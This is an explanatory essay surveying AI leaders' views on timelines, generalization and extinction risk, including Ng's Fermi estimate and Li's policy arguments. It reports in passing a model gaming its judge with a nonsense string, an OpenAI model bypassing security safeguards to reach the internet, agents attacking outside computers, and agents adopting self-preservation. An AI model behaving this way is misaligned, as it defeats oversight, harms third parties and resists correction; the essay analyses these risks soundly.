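Sutskever accepted that evolution did the rest of the training for sight and movement, which animals have needed for hundreds of millions of years. He remembered recognising cars at five, probably well enough to drive. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them specifically. He inferred that people have a better general method of learning. If so, somebody could in principle find that method and run it on a computer, though he allowed that human neurons might do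 more computation than researchers think, which would make this harder.

This is a good argument that something better than current training is possible, but a weaker argument that AI needs it. Each person has to learn a trade from scratch, whereas a developer can train a model once, however wastefully, and then run millions of copies. Learning poorly from few examples is therefore a serious obstacle only where examples are scarce, as in a new field of research or the habits of one office. Those cases matter a great deal, but a model could take over much of the economy without handling them well.

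His opening puzzle has also weakened since he described it. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, which is hard to reconcile with a large gap between test scores and usefulness in programming. Wide use of coding models does not close the separate gap in how efficiently people and models learn.

### Value functions and emotions

Sutskever suggested that part of the human advantage may be what reinforcement learning researchers call a value function, an estimate made partway through a task of how well it is going. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the model takes thousands of steps, produces an answer and receives a score, and the algorithm applies that one score to every step, so the model learns nothing until it has finished. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't need to finish the game to know that the last move was bad. Similarly, a model with a good value function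 that spent a thousand steps on an unworkable approach to a proof could learn from the mistake as soon as the estimate fell.

Sutskever thought human emotions might serve this purpose. He recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man was still articulate and did well on puzzles, but he took hours to choose a pair of socks and made terrible financial decisions. In Sutskever's view, emotions are fairly simple, and that may be why they still guide people tolerably well in a world quite unlike the one they evolved in. Learner drivers can tell immediately when they are driving badly, and can improve without anyone scoring their performance.

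Sutskever presented the idea as a suggestion, and one case that he remembered reading about does not establish much, but his position does not depend on it. He said that anything a model can do with a value function it can also do without one, only more slowly, and that the fundamental problem is generalization. When Patel asked how to solve that, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that "circumstances make it hard to discuss in detail". He may have good commercial reasons for secrecy, but outsiders who can assess his account of the problem have no way to assess his ideas for solving it.

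### From one leap to gradual release

SSI's original plan was to build a safe superintelligence with no intermediate products, which Sutskever called a straight shot. The plan was attractive because a company with nothing to sell could ignore the market and avoid the compromises that competition imposes. Sutskever answered "Maybe" when Patel asked him in November 2025 whether this was still the plan.

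Sutskever gave two reasons for hesitating. The first was that timelines might turn out to be long, and a company cannot stay out of sight forever. The second was that he had changed his mind the previous year and now put more weight on releasing AI incrementally and in advance, because people, including most of those who work on AI, cannot imagine a system much more powerful than the ones they use. He said that seeing such a system at work would affect people in a way that reading an essay about it cannot. He hedged on whether SSI would change its plans. Patel added that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them and corrected the failures. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release.

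He thinks the term AGI has misled people because it suggests a mind that can already do everything when it arrives. Humans would not count as AGI by that standard, since they lack most knowledge and learn what they need as they go. He would build something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", which would learn to be a doctor or a programmer by working as one. Current models largely lack this ability to keep learning while in use, which is called continual learning.

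Such a system could become very powerful even if it never redesigned itself, and Sutskever said of the danger that "the whole problem is the power." Patel pointed out that copies of the system could learn every job in the economy at once and then pool what they had learned, which people cannot do. Sutskever agreed that very rapid economic growth was possible. He doubted that one company would keep all the gains, because he expected competitors to specialise, but he admitted that Patel's counterargument was valid and that he was relying on intuition.

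He also predicted that once AI began to feel powerful, fierce competitors would start to work together on safety, governments and the public would want to act, and AI companies would become much more paranoid. A year later these predictions look very good. Employees of rival companies have jointly asked for the means to slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each delayed training. Sutskever also said it would help to cap the power of the strongest systems, though he did not know how. At the end of November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI asked AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each increase, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

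This success is slightly awkward for him because the models that frightened the companies came from the approach he expected to fall short. He had always said it would make some progress, but it made enough to change people's behaviour within a year.

### Rumours and silence in 2026

Sutskever has said little in public about any of this in 2026. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quoted him in September as saying that AI will one day do everything people can do, but the line comes from a speech he gave in June 2025. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI concerned the company's departure from its original purpose, not how to build AGI. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

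SSI has been just as quiet. As of late August it had published no research, and for a long time a handful of interviews with its founder were the only real description of its product, as 机器之心 noted. In August the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, then said he had been trying a new model that would be the most important release of the year. He did not name it, but a16z is one of SSI's backers. Another commentator passed on an unverified rumour that a company outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. If SSI did have such a model, it would strongly support Sutskever's diagnosis, but an investor's hints are very weak evidence that it does.

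### Karpathy's decade of agents

In October 2025, when Karpathy was independent of the large AI companies, he gave his own interview to Patel. Patel published it as *Andrej Karpathy*, with a subtitle putting AGI a decade away. People in the industry had been calling 2025 the year of agents, and Karpathy replied that this would be the decade of agents. Fortune (2025) called this a "sobering assessment".

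Karpathy's definition of an agent was demanding. He meant something a manager would hire in place of an employee or an intern, which Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy*, pointed out is different from the meaning Willison prefers. Karpathy already used coding agents every day and found them impressive. But he said nobody would give one an intern's job, because agents were not intelligent enough, could not operate a computer properly, handled images and sound poorly, and forgot whatever a colleague told them.

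The last fault, which Karpathy and Sutskever both stress, is that models do not retain what they learn in use. Karpathy compared what a model learns in training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the text it is currently reading to working memory. Patel roughly estimated that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its parameters for each word fragment of training text, but holds about 320 kilobytes for each fragment it is currently reading, some 35 million times as much. A model can therefore learn quickly during a conversation, but when the conversation ends it starts again from where it was. People seem to transfer the day's experience into long-term memory during sleep, and Karpathy said language models had no equivalent.

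He explained that one obvious remedy, having models write out their reflections and train on them, tends to fail because a model's answers cover only a narrow part of the possible range. ChatGPT, he said, has about three jokes. Each reflection on a book chapter may look sensible, but ten of them will be nearly the same, and a model that trains on too much of its own output gets worse.

He also thinks models remember too much. They can recite a random sequence after seeing it once or twice, which no person can do, so they can rely on memory instead of finding general patterns. He wanted developers to strip out most of the knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of perhaps a billion parameters, which would reason well and look up facts.

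Karpathy's harshest remarks were about reinforcement learning, which he called terrible, though better than what came before it. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a mathematics problem and three reach the right answer. The algorithm then makes every step in those three more likely, including the wrong turns that the model happened to recover from. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long piece of work yields a single bit of information. A person would review the solution and work out which parts were useful.

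Scoring each step would be better, but Karpathy was less hopeful about this than Sutskever, who told Patel that doubting whether networks could learn to do it showed a lack of faith in deep learning. Developers usually use a second language model to do the scoring, and the first model learns to exploit its weaknesses. Karpathy described a training run in which the scores suddenly became perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judging model had never seen that string and happened to give it full marks. Developers can train the judge to reject it, but other strings will also get high scores. He guessed that the training algorithms needed another three to five important changes.

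Sutskever and Karpathy therefore see many of the same flaws in current models, but they differ on what would fix them. Sutskever suspects that one deep principle is missing, and he looks to the human brain for clues about it. Karpathy is wary of such comparisons because evolution produced animals, whereas models are made by imitating text on the internet. He mostly expects better data, chips and algorithms to contribute about equally. This makes his view less radical than Sutskever's, and further ordinary progress could more easily change his mind.

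### AGI without a break in the economy

Karpathy kept to OpenAI's original definition of AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He noted that people now usually leave out physical work, which he guessed was 80% to 90% of the economy. Even in call centres, where the work is repetitive and entirely digital, he expected AI to take about 80% of the volume while people handled the rest and supervised the AI.

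He had once looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in GDP figures and could not find it. Growth in the leading economies had stayed near 2% a year because each technology spread slowly. He expected AGI to spread just as slowly and leave the growth rate about the same. On this view, an intelligence explosion has been under way for centuries, and AI that helps engineers build better AI continues what compilers and search engines began.

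Patel objected that AGI would supply labour itself, as if billions of skilled people had arrived. He said that growth had jumped before, from about 0.2% to 2% with the Industrial Revolution, and that Hong Kong and Shenzhen had managed more than 10% for decades. The disagreement is large, because an economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in about 35 years and one that grows by 20% doubles in less than four. Karpathy answered that Patel was assuming a sudden jump to a fully flexible mind in a box, while he expected systems that did some things well and failed at others. That describes the transition well, but it does not explain why growth should stay at 2% once the systems can do nearly everything, as his own definition of AGI requires. Karpathy said he was willing to be convinced either way.

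He still worried about the outcome. He thought people would most likely lose control gradually, as they put automated systems everywhere and fewer and fewer people understood how the whole worked. He imagined many competing systems, each acting on somebody's behalf, with some going rogue and others fighting them off. Society could lose control this way even if no single machine took over.

### What changed for Karpathy

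Karpathy's long timeline came partly from his own experience with coding agents. He had just spent over a month writing nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every stage of building a small chatbot, and the agents had been little help. He had written his own routine for coordinating eight processors, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They were good at code that is common on the internet but bad at the kind nobody had written before, which makes up most of AI research. When Patel remarked that this bore on whether AI could soon automate AI research, Karpathy agreed that it was why his timelines were longer than other people's.

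That reason did not last long. In 2026 Karpathy said that coding agents had begun to work in December 2025, two months after the interview. In May 2026 he took the job at Anthropic, where his work is to use Claude to speed up pretraining research.

Neither the remark about December nor the new job amounts to a new date for AGI. "Working" as a programming tool is a lower standard than replacing an employee, and someone who expected ten years of hard problems might well join a leading company to solve them. The job is also consistent with his statements in October that researchers would need intelligent models to clean up pretraining data, and that promising ideas from academic papers had to be shown to work at the scale of a frontier company.

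It is safer to infer that he has changed his mind about only one part of his argument. He had doubted that agents could contribute much to AI research, and he now leads work that depends on their contributions. Continual learning and the flaws of reinforcement learning may be as difficult as he thought, but agents are giving him more help with them than he expected.

### What supports a date

Sutskever said it would take "5 to 20" years, or until sometime between 2030 and 2045, for somebody to build a system that learns as well as a person and then surpasses people. He gave no reasons. Karpathy said, "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me," and explained what that feeling was based on. He had watched about 15 years of predictions in AI and had spent five of those years working on self-driving cars at Tesla, where every gain in reliability took as much work as the last.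 He thought the remaining problems were hard but solvable.

The existence of human beings supports the claim that better learning is possible, but it doesn't show when machines will achieve it, just as the existence of birds didn't show engineers in 1800 when people would fly. Any estimate of the date has to depend on how many important ideas are missing and how quickly the field finds them. On the pace of discovery, Karpathy said he had lived through two or three upheavals that changed how the whole field looked.

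The forecast depends heavily on how many new ideas AI still needs. As a rough calculation, suppose ideas of that size turn up at random, once every five years on average. If AI needs one more, the chance that someone finds it within five years is 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%. If it needs three more, the chance of finding them all is only about 8% within five years and about 76% within twenty. Someone who could not tell whether AI needed one or three might reasonably say five to twenty years. That range would reflect not knowing what is missing, and it should allow some chance of earlier and later dates. One idea every five years is probably too slow a rate, because far more people work on AI now than in 2012 and agents have started to help them.

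The early end of Sutskever's range is also close to Hassabis's date. Hassabis too suspects that one or two ideas are missing, but he is among those who think the danger is near, so believing that new ideas are needed does not by itself make someone less worried.

### Whether a later arrival would be safer

A later arrival would give regulators and alignment researchers the extra time that Amodei wants for them. Sutskever also hopes that the discovery about generalization that produces superintelligence will make it easier to align, because unreliable generalization may be part of what makes alignment difficult. The hope is reasonable, but a system that generalizes better would also be better at pursuing a bad aim.

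But a missing idea could also make superintelligence arrive more abruptly. If abilities grow smoothly with scale, each model gives some warning about the next, whereas a new idea gives much less. If Sutskever is right that a modest amount of computing power is enough to show that an idea works, a small company could find one in private, and the data centres that others built for scaling could already run it. He expects the first release to show everyone that something different is possible without revealing how the method works, and competitors to then try to work it out. That sounds like the start of a race, at the moment when the new systems would be least familiar. His move towards gradual release would partly address this by letting people see such a system early, but it applies only to SSI, and he has not firmly committed SSI to it.

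People get more warning in Karpathy's version, but they could see the danger coming for years and still do little about it. An extra decade would help only if they used it to keep track of the systems they were handing work to.

Some harm can occur without the missing idea. Existing methods produced both the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face incident and Claude Mythos Preview. Even if Sutskever is right about what superintelligence requires, governments will still have to deal with systems like these in the meantime.

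## The view that extinction warnings are science fiction

Sutskever and Karpathy differ from Amodei over methods and timelines, but both take the danger of very powerful AI seriously. Andrew Ng does not believe that AI threatens humanity's survival. He expects artificial general intelligence to take decades, and he thinks warnings of extinction frighten students out of the field and lead governments to write bad laws. Fei-Fei Li is also impatient with the warnings, but her argument is about how governments should use evidence. Someone could accept her argument and still think Ng is far too confident that the danger is small.

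### Motors, blenders and models

Ng gave his fullest account of his view in December 2023, at a US Senate forum. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* compared AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology whose dangers depend on what people do with it. His main example was the electric motor. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could run equipment in a laboratory that makes a biological weapon. He argued that it makes sense to regulate weapons, biological products and medical devices, but not motors.

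Ng wants governments to treat AI the same way. By his definition, a model that a company is still testing in its data centre is technology, "essentially a piece of math". It becomes an application when engineers use it to build something for a particular purpose, such as diagnosing disease, and he thinks regulators should step in only then. He therefore criticized a recent White House order for judging a model's risk by the computing power that went into it.

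Ng asked for quite a lot of regulation of AI applications. The rules would get stricter as an application became more dangerous and reached more people, so a company whose chatbot had 100 million users would face more rules than a research project with 100 users. Large platforms would have to let government agencies, academics and journalists see what their products were doing. Ng noted that for years even YouTube's employees were not broadly aware that a system they had tuned to hold viewers' attention was spreading hateful videos.

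The comparison with motors fits most present uses of AI, but it works less well for a system that can act before it is sold. A motor cannot leave its test bench, whereas in 2026 an internal OpenAI model bypassed its security safeguards and reached the internet. Rules that apply only once a model becomes a product would have taken effect too late.

### One chance in ten million

Ng told the senators that he had spoken to many of the leading people who worry about AI causing human extinction, but said, "I just don't get it." He saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone. Most of the arguments he had heard came down to "it could happen", which he said he could no more disprove than the claim that radio signals from Earth will lead aliens to find us and wipe us out. He added that people overestimate the chance of a disaster they can picture, so averaging experts' guesses is a poor way to measure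 the risk.

He proposed a Fermi estimate instead, a rough calculation that breaks an unknown quantity into parts that are easier to guess. His worked example covered the next hundred years and had three steps:

1. A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity. Ng put this at less than 1 in 1,000.
2. Other leading AI systems fail to notice and stop it. He put this at less than 1 in 100.
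3. The rogue system gets the means to kill everyone, perhaps by gaining access to nuclear weapons or manipulating people who have it. He put this at less than 1 in 100 as well.

Multiplying them gives 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000,000. At that rate, he wrote, AI would take about a billion years to cause extinction.

Ng called the calculation hypothetical and admitted that some of his assumptions were debatable, though he believed the risk was "vanishingly small". Because he published his inputs, anyone can change them. Using 5%, 20% and 20% gives 1 in 500, which is 20,000 times higher than his estimate. Ng supports each of his figures with only a few sentences, so his estimate depends mostly on three guesses.

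Also, the multiplication is correct only if the figure for the other systems is the chance that they fail *given that one has already gone rogue*. Companies train their models by similar methods, so a fault that corrupts one may well be present in the rest. A system clever enough to escape notice is also more likely to be clever enough to get hold of weapons. Both links make the true probability higher than the one Ng gets by judging each step separately.

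A more general objection is that a very small probability is a bold claim. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that Ng has misunderstood the problem, and that if he has, the real risk is 1 in 100. That possibility alone adds 1 in 10,000 to the total, which is a thousand times his estimate of 1 in 10 million. To defend his estimate, he would have to be almost certain that he had overlooked nothing. Aircraft engineers can sometimes justify numbers that small because they have records of many millions of flights, but nobody has such records for advanced AI.

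The example also covers only one route to one outcome. Ng lists biological weapons and cyberattacks as separate dangers, and he doesn't count a future in which people survive but permanently lose control, which is closer to what Karpathy fears. A late date for AGI explains little of the low figure, because even if AGI took forty years to arrive, sixty of Ng's hundred years would be left. So he must be relying on people and other AI systems to keep a rogue system in check.

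These are good reasons to distrust Ng's estimate, but they are not a basis for a better one. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% (Fortune, 2026). That is at least a million times Ng's figure, which covers a century. Hubinger's inputs need to be justified as much as Ng's do.

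### Why Ng puts AGI decades away

Ng defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In November 2025, he wrote in The Batch, the newsletter of his company DeepLearning.AI, that AGI was "decades away or longer". He was using AI every day to build things he could not have built a year earlier. But he would not trust a leading model by itself to prioritize his calendar, screen job applications or choose his lunch, all tasks that businesses give junior staff. One of his teams had built a decent program for screening applications, but only after a lot of work adapting the model to the job.

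He gave three reasons for this. Models handle text much better than images, sound or other kinds of data. Engineers have to supply each application with the right background information by hand. Developers have only a few inefficient ways to get a model to learn from feedback as it repeats a task. Karpathy and Sutskever also criticize this last weakness, but Karpathy expected it to take about a decade to fix, and Sutskever's range starts at five years. All three saw much the same weakness in the models of late 2025, so their dates differ mainly because they disagree about how fast researchers will fix it. Ng does not explain in his letter why that should take several decades.

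Andrew Ng came closer to an explanation in August 2026, when he shared a stage with Li and Geoffrey Hinton at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. He said people have a huge advantage in context because they have spent decades in conversations and know their colleagues, customers and businesses. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) quotes him as seeing no plausible path for AI to close that gap "for many decades". At the same event, Hinton expected AI to be smarter than people at everything within "the next few to 20 years" and "probably less", according to The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology’s risk to jobs* (2026).

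The context argument is right about a model that is new to a business. It is less convincing over decades, because much of what an experienced employee knows is in messages, documents and meetings, and companies can give AI systems access to all of those. As in his argument about extinction, Ng reports that he cannot see a path, which is informative given his experience but weaker than showing that there isn't one.

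### What Ng thinks fear costs

Ng's letter of November 2025 began with an email from an 18-year-old who was afraid that there would be no meaningful work left for him by the time he graduated. Ng had already raised concerns about the effect of such fears on young people in his Senate statement and in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a Halloween letter in The Batch, where the young people were staying out of AI because they did not want to contribute to human extinction. He also told the senators that officials have limited time for AI, and that focusing on catastrophes may distract them from products that are already risky.

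His strongest example is nuclear power. Ng (2026) wrote in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that oil companies spent years making people afraid of it. In his account, governments then built fewer reactors, and air pollution from the fuels used instead caused millions of early deaths. Ng fears that governments will hold back AI in the same way. Amodei also thinks that delay leads to deaths, but he and Ng disagree about how much caution is excessive.

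The claim about distraction has less support. Ana Maria Constantin, reporting on Ng's Bloomberg interview, pointed out that a single paragraph of the European Union's AI Act covers both the risks he wants governments to put first and the loss of control that he dismisses. Lawmakers can evidently address both in one law, though their staff may still neglect one of them. And in March 2026 Ng himself cited a British study in which talk of extinction largely failed to alarm the public, while messages about warfare, the environment, jobs and children worked better. If that was so, fear of extinction can't have distracted people much from other risks.

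### A risk that Ng accepts

Ng accepts that AI poses some risks. In 2023 he expected tools that find software flaws to help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can fix the flaws they find. He allowed for one exception, when the attacker has much better AI than the victim, as a hostile state might against a regional bank. By mid-2026, Claude Mythos Preview had made that exception urgent. Ng wrote in The Batch that there was "a legitimate risk" that attackers would exploit flaws before defenders had time to find and fix them.

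Ng therefore accepted a new White House executive order, though he described it as "a close call". The order required more work on defence and set up a voluntary arrangement for leading companies to share their models with the government. He still worried that a real danger would give lobbyists a better excuse for excessive rules. He compared the problem to the licensing of hair braiders. Because a braider with poor hygiene could give a client lice, many American states require hundreds of hours of training for a licence. Ng would rather have no rules for braiders than these training requirements.

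Ng moved some way from the line he drew in 2023 between technology and applications when he called the arrangement reasonable. Officials examine a leading model before deciding how worried to be, so in his terms they are looking at technology rather than an application. They have good reason to, because a model that can find security flaws is dangerous before anyone builds a product from it.

The same model, Mythos, led Amodei to call for compulsory testing. Ng agrees with him that it was dangerous, but doubts that governments can regulate without going too far. He advises those unsure of their own judgement to slow down and assess the problem first.

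Ng told the senators that a chatbot can give sensible advice on winning an Olympic medal, but winning one remains very hard, and he thought the laboratory work needed for a biological weapon was hard in the same way. He expected AI to let well-funded drug companies produce many cures quickly and cheaply before it let a small terrorist group make a weapon. People can therefore watch for those cures as a warning. But the warning might come late, because drug makers have to prove in long trials that a cure is safe, whereas a weapon only has to cause harm.

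### Who gains from the warnings

Ng also questions why people in the industry talk about extinction. In 2023 he argued that large companies had a reason to exaggerate the danger, because frightened governments might require licences and reports that would "pull up the ladder" behind those companies. An established company can afford a department to deal with such rules, but a start-up may not be able to. He also thought charities could raise money to fight threats they had invented, and individuals could earn speaking fees.

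In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, an older letter from The Batch that a blog reposted in December 2025, Ng wrote that talk of danger helps a company attract investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a great deal. It also lets the company promise that its own AI, unlike its competitors', will be safe. By August 2026 he was saying that companies that had warned of extinction were now lobbying against open-weight models. According to The AI Corner, he explains this by saying that a company that has spent billions on a closed model loses out if somebody else gives a similar one away.

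Ng told Bloomberg in September 2026 that the industry had stoked fears of catastrophe earlier in the boom and was doing so again. The new warnings had started on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Ng saw the warnings as a campaign, but Constantin writes that her outlet's reporting found people imitating one another without coordinating.

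Coxon anticipated the accusation in his post, which Twin Cities PBS quotes. He wrote that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives choose milder words for the press than they use in private. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, said that more senior employees are more concerned, according to Fortune. Outsiders cannot easily check these insiders' claims about their colleagues. If true, the claims count against the idea that the fear is for show, because people exaggerating for publicity would presumably be calmer in private.

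Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, collects harder evidence about the motives behind the warnings. Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He did not work in technology at the time. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10% or higher. Ng would object that this is only an average of opinions, which is a fair complaint about the survey as a measure of the risk. But the survey is quite strong evidence about motives, because most of these researchers have no company to promote.

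Slowing down is also expensive. Anthropic has put off pretraining a model, and the rules Amodei proposed in November would fall hardest on the leading companies. But a leading company might accept an expensive rule if it hurt rivals more, so the expense alone does not rule out self-interest. Rob Reich, a senior fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), offered a different defence after the Chinese company DeepSeek built a model close to the best at a fraction of the cost. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), he said that this success disproved the idea that safety advocacy is merely corporate protectionism. But DeepSeek's success seems just as likely to have given American companies a new reason to want protection.

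People who dismiss the danger have interests as well. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said there was "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday and suspected that people who warned of one had ulterior motives, as Hong reported in *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (2026). Huang's company sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. Ng, whom NBC News has described as a "researcher-turned-educator-turned-investor", sells AI courses and builds start-ups that use other companies' models. Two of the harms he attributes to hype are that students avoid such courses and investors avoid such start-ups.

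The charge of fear-mongering is therefore plausible for some lobbying against open models, but it poorly explains why so many researchers are afraid. Ng partly concedes this, writing in March 2026 that he respects people who sincerely believe in the risk of extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, goes further and accepts that the people giving the warnings mean them. But he doesn't think their belief is a reason for anyone else to share it, and says that nearly all of the AI safety community belongs to one intellectual movement, the Rationalists. If he is right, agreement among a hundred worried people in the movement may be weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgements.

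### Li's case for science in policy

Li summarized her view in an article for the Financial Times in February 2025, before an AI summit in Paris. According to TechCrunch's report on the article, she wanted policy to be based on "science, not science fiction", and asked governments to deal with AI as it is instead of imagining "utopia or apocalypse". She thought it was important for governments to understand that chatbots have no intentions, free will or consciousness.

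Most people who fear a loss of control do not base their case on AI being conscious, though Li's point does correct many films. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked outside computers, and whether they were conscious made no difference to the victims. Li was also writing about chatbots and assistants, and agents have become much more common since.

Her best-known intervention was against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models above a certain cost or amount of computing power. Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, argued that the bill would make developers liable for misuse they could not foresee. She thought its required "kill switch", a means of shutting a model down, would scare people away from building on open models, because someone might shut down a model they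 depended on. She argued that this would hurt university researchers most, because they rely on open models. She also objected that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry, answered Li point by point in *Dear Fei-Fei*. He wrote that, as he understood the latest version of the bill, the kill switch did not apply to an open model once it had left its developer's control. The bill asked only for reasonable safeguards, and companies had already promised much of what it required. Yoshua Bengio called the bill "positive and reasonable" in an article for Fortune (2024). Marcus's reply seriously weakens Li's argument about open models, and her worry about universities was partly hypothetical, since she accepted that academic models fell below the $100 million threshold. Her point about liability holds up better, and Ng made a similar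 one in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, his letter against the bill.

The governor vetoed SB 1047 that September. Li had written that she was "not anti-AI governance" and had offered to help with a better bill, and she then helped lead the expert group that advised the governor. The Governor of California (2025) described the group's task as a scientific analysis of where the most capable models were heading and what risks they carried. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the group's results in June 2025, with Li among the authors. It proposed principles for "evidence-based" laws that balance safety and innovation, according to Inside Global Tech (2025). California Compute credits the report with directly shaping SB 53, the transparency law that California passed that autumn.

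An analysis of where models are heading has to consider harms that have not happened yet, so Li's standard of "science" evidently does not require waiting for a disaster. Amodei could in principle meet that standard by showing regulators his company's test results.

In an extract from the August 2026 panel that Vegas PBS broadcast, she criticized both "doomerism" and "total utopian talk", and said that AI would cause harm if people did not use it properly. She preferred rules for particular fields that already have regulators, such as health care, finance and transport, according to WAV Group's *AI Legends* (2026). That is close to Ng's position on applications. But she pointed out that physicists publish most of their work while governments keep uranium under tight control. The comparison leaves room for strict control of some parts of AI technology itself, which Ng has generally opposed.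 She also mostly blames the extremes of public debate, including how journalists report it, while Ng accuses AI companies of stirring up fear for profit.

### Whether a warning needs a path

Ng's request for a plausible path to extinction is reasonable up to a point. Without a test of this kind, governments would have to take every imaginable catastrophe seriously, including Ng's example of aliens. But the test can become impossible to pass. A warning fails if it names no path, but describing a path in detail adds steps, and by Ng's method each extra step makes it less likely. If there were a thousand separate ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10%. A sceptic who considered them one at a time could still correctly call each of them far-fetched.

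Forecasters can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the steps that will lead to it. In 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked other people's computers. Nobody in 2023 could have listed the steps that led to the attack, but someone could have predicted that agents with more ability and less supervision would eventually do something like this.

Hinton gave the Las Vegas audience a possible mechanism for extinction, though not a full path to it. An agent with a goal has to set itself smaller goals, just as a person who wants to go to Europe first has to get to an airport. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, and Hinton said researchers had already seen agents adopt self-preservation as one of these smaller goals. Ng acknowledged the security risks but objected to people describing generative AI as "a separate species" that might one day rule the planet. He attributed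 models' hacking skill to their training on the public internet, from which they learn a bit of everything.

Both of them could be right about that, since a model might learn hacking from the internet and still use it for a purpose nobody gave it. Ng's own method allows for such evidence. He estimated a chance of less than 1 in 1,000 that a leading system would go rogue and choose a goal fatal to humanity, partly because the models of 2023 had already learned that people wanted them to obey the law and avoid harm. The agents of 2026 had presumably learned this too, but some of them still broke into computers. The incident falls well short of what Ng described, because the agents were not trying to wipe anyone out, but it weakens the reason he gave for his estimate. His public position had hardly changed by September 2026.

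## Will scaling current methods reach general intelligence soon?

In February 2026, Dario Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within ten years at 90%. Three months earlier, Andrew Ng had written that AGI was decades away or longer. They do disagree about where the technology is going, but some of the difference between their forecasts disappears once "current methods", "general intelligence" and "soon" have definite meanings.

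### What the question means

Amodei takes a broad view of what counts as a current method. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told Patel that he still holds a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute". On this view, clever techniques matter very little and seven things matter a lot: the amount of computing power, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working as training grows, and two technical conditions that keep the calculation stable. Predicting the next word is one such objective and reaching a goal for a reward is another, so reinforcement learning was part of the hypothesis from the start.

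Sutskever's criticism begins with pretraining, where the supply of data is finite. His only question about reinforcement learning was whether it was the best use of the computers. If "current methods" means pretraining alone, he and Amodei have little to disagree about, because Amodei's approach adds reinforcement learning to pretraining. They disagree about generalization if the term covers both stages.

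Amodei bases his case on what he saw at OpenAI. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sweep of the web and began to do things nobody had trained it for, such as continuing a numerical pattern in a list of house prices. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way as companies move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. Patel asked why companies would pay for exercises that teach a model to use Slack if it could learn on the job. Amodei answered that the exercises are meant to provide breadth, not to cover every skill. That is a reasonable answer, and people can check it by seeing whether models need fewer such exercises for each new program.

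Amodei concedes Sutskever's central observation that models train on trillions of word fragments, far more than any person sees. He guesses that this doesn't matter, because a model starts from random numbers while a brain starts with what evolution gave it, so pretraining takes the place of some of evolution as well as some of a person's learning. This doesn't explain Sutskever's example of programming, which evolution didn't prepare anyone for.

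Amodei's hypothesis is hard to refute. If somebody found the better way of learning that Sutskever is looking for, it would still need computing power, data and an objective, so Amodei could count it as one more objective that scales. The hypothesis does rule out a small company, such as the one Sutskever founded, overtaking much larger ones because it had a cleverer idea.

Amodei and Ng define general intelligence differently. Amodei's threshold is a system that beats Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works alone for weeks. Ng's is a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, including managing a calendar. A model could prove famous theorems and still fail Ng's test. But a model that couldn't learn the habits of a workplace would also struggle to work alone for weeks, as Amodei requires, so the definitions explain only part of their disagreement.

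The dates matter more:

| Leader | Expectation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 90% within ten years, possibly in one or two | Essay of January 2026; Patel, February 2026 |
| Suleyman | Models exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest | Lichtenberg, 2026 |
| Legg | About an even chance of human-level AI by 2028 | Public statements over more than a decade |
| Schulman | AI able to do his job in about five years | Interview with Patel, May 2024 |
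| Hassabis | 50% chance of all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade | Davos, January 2026 |
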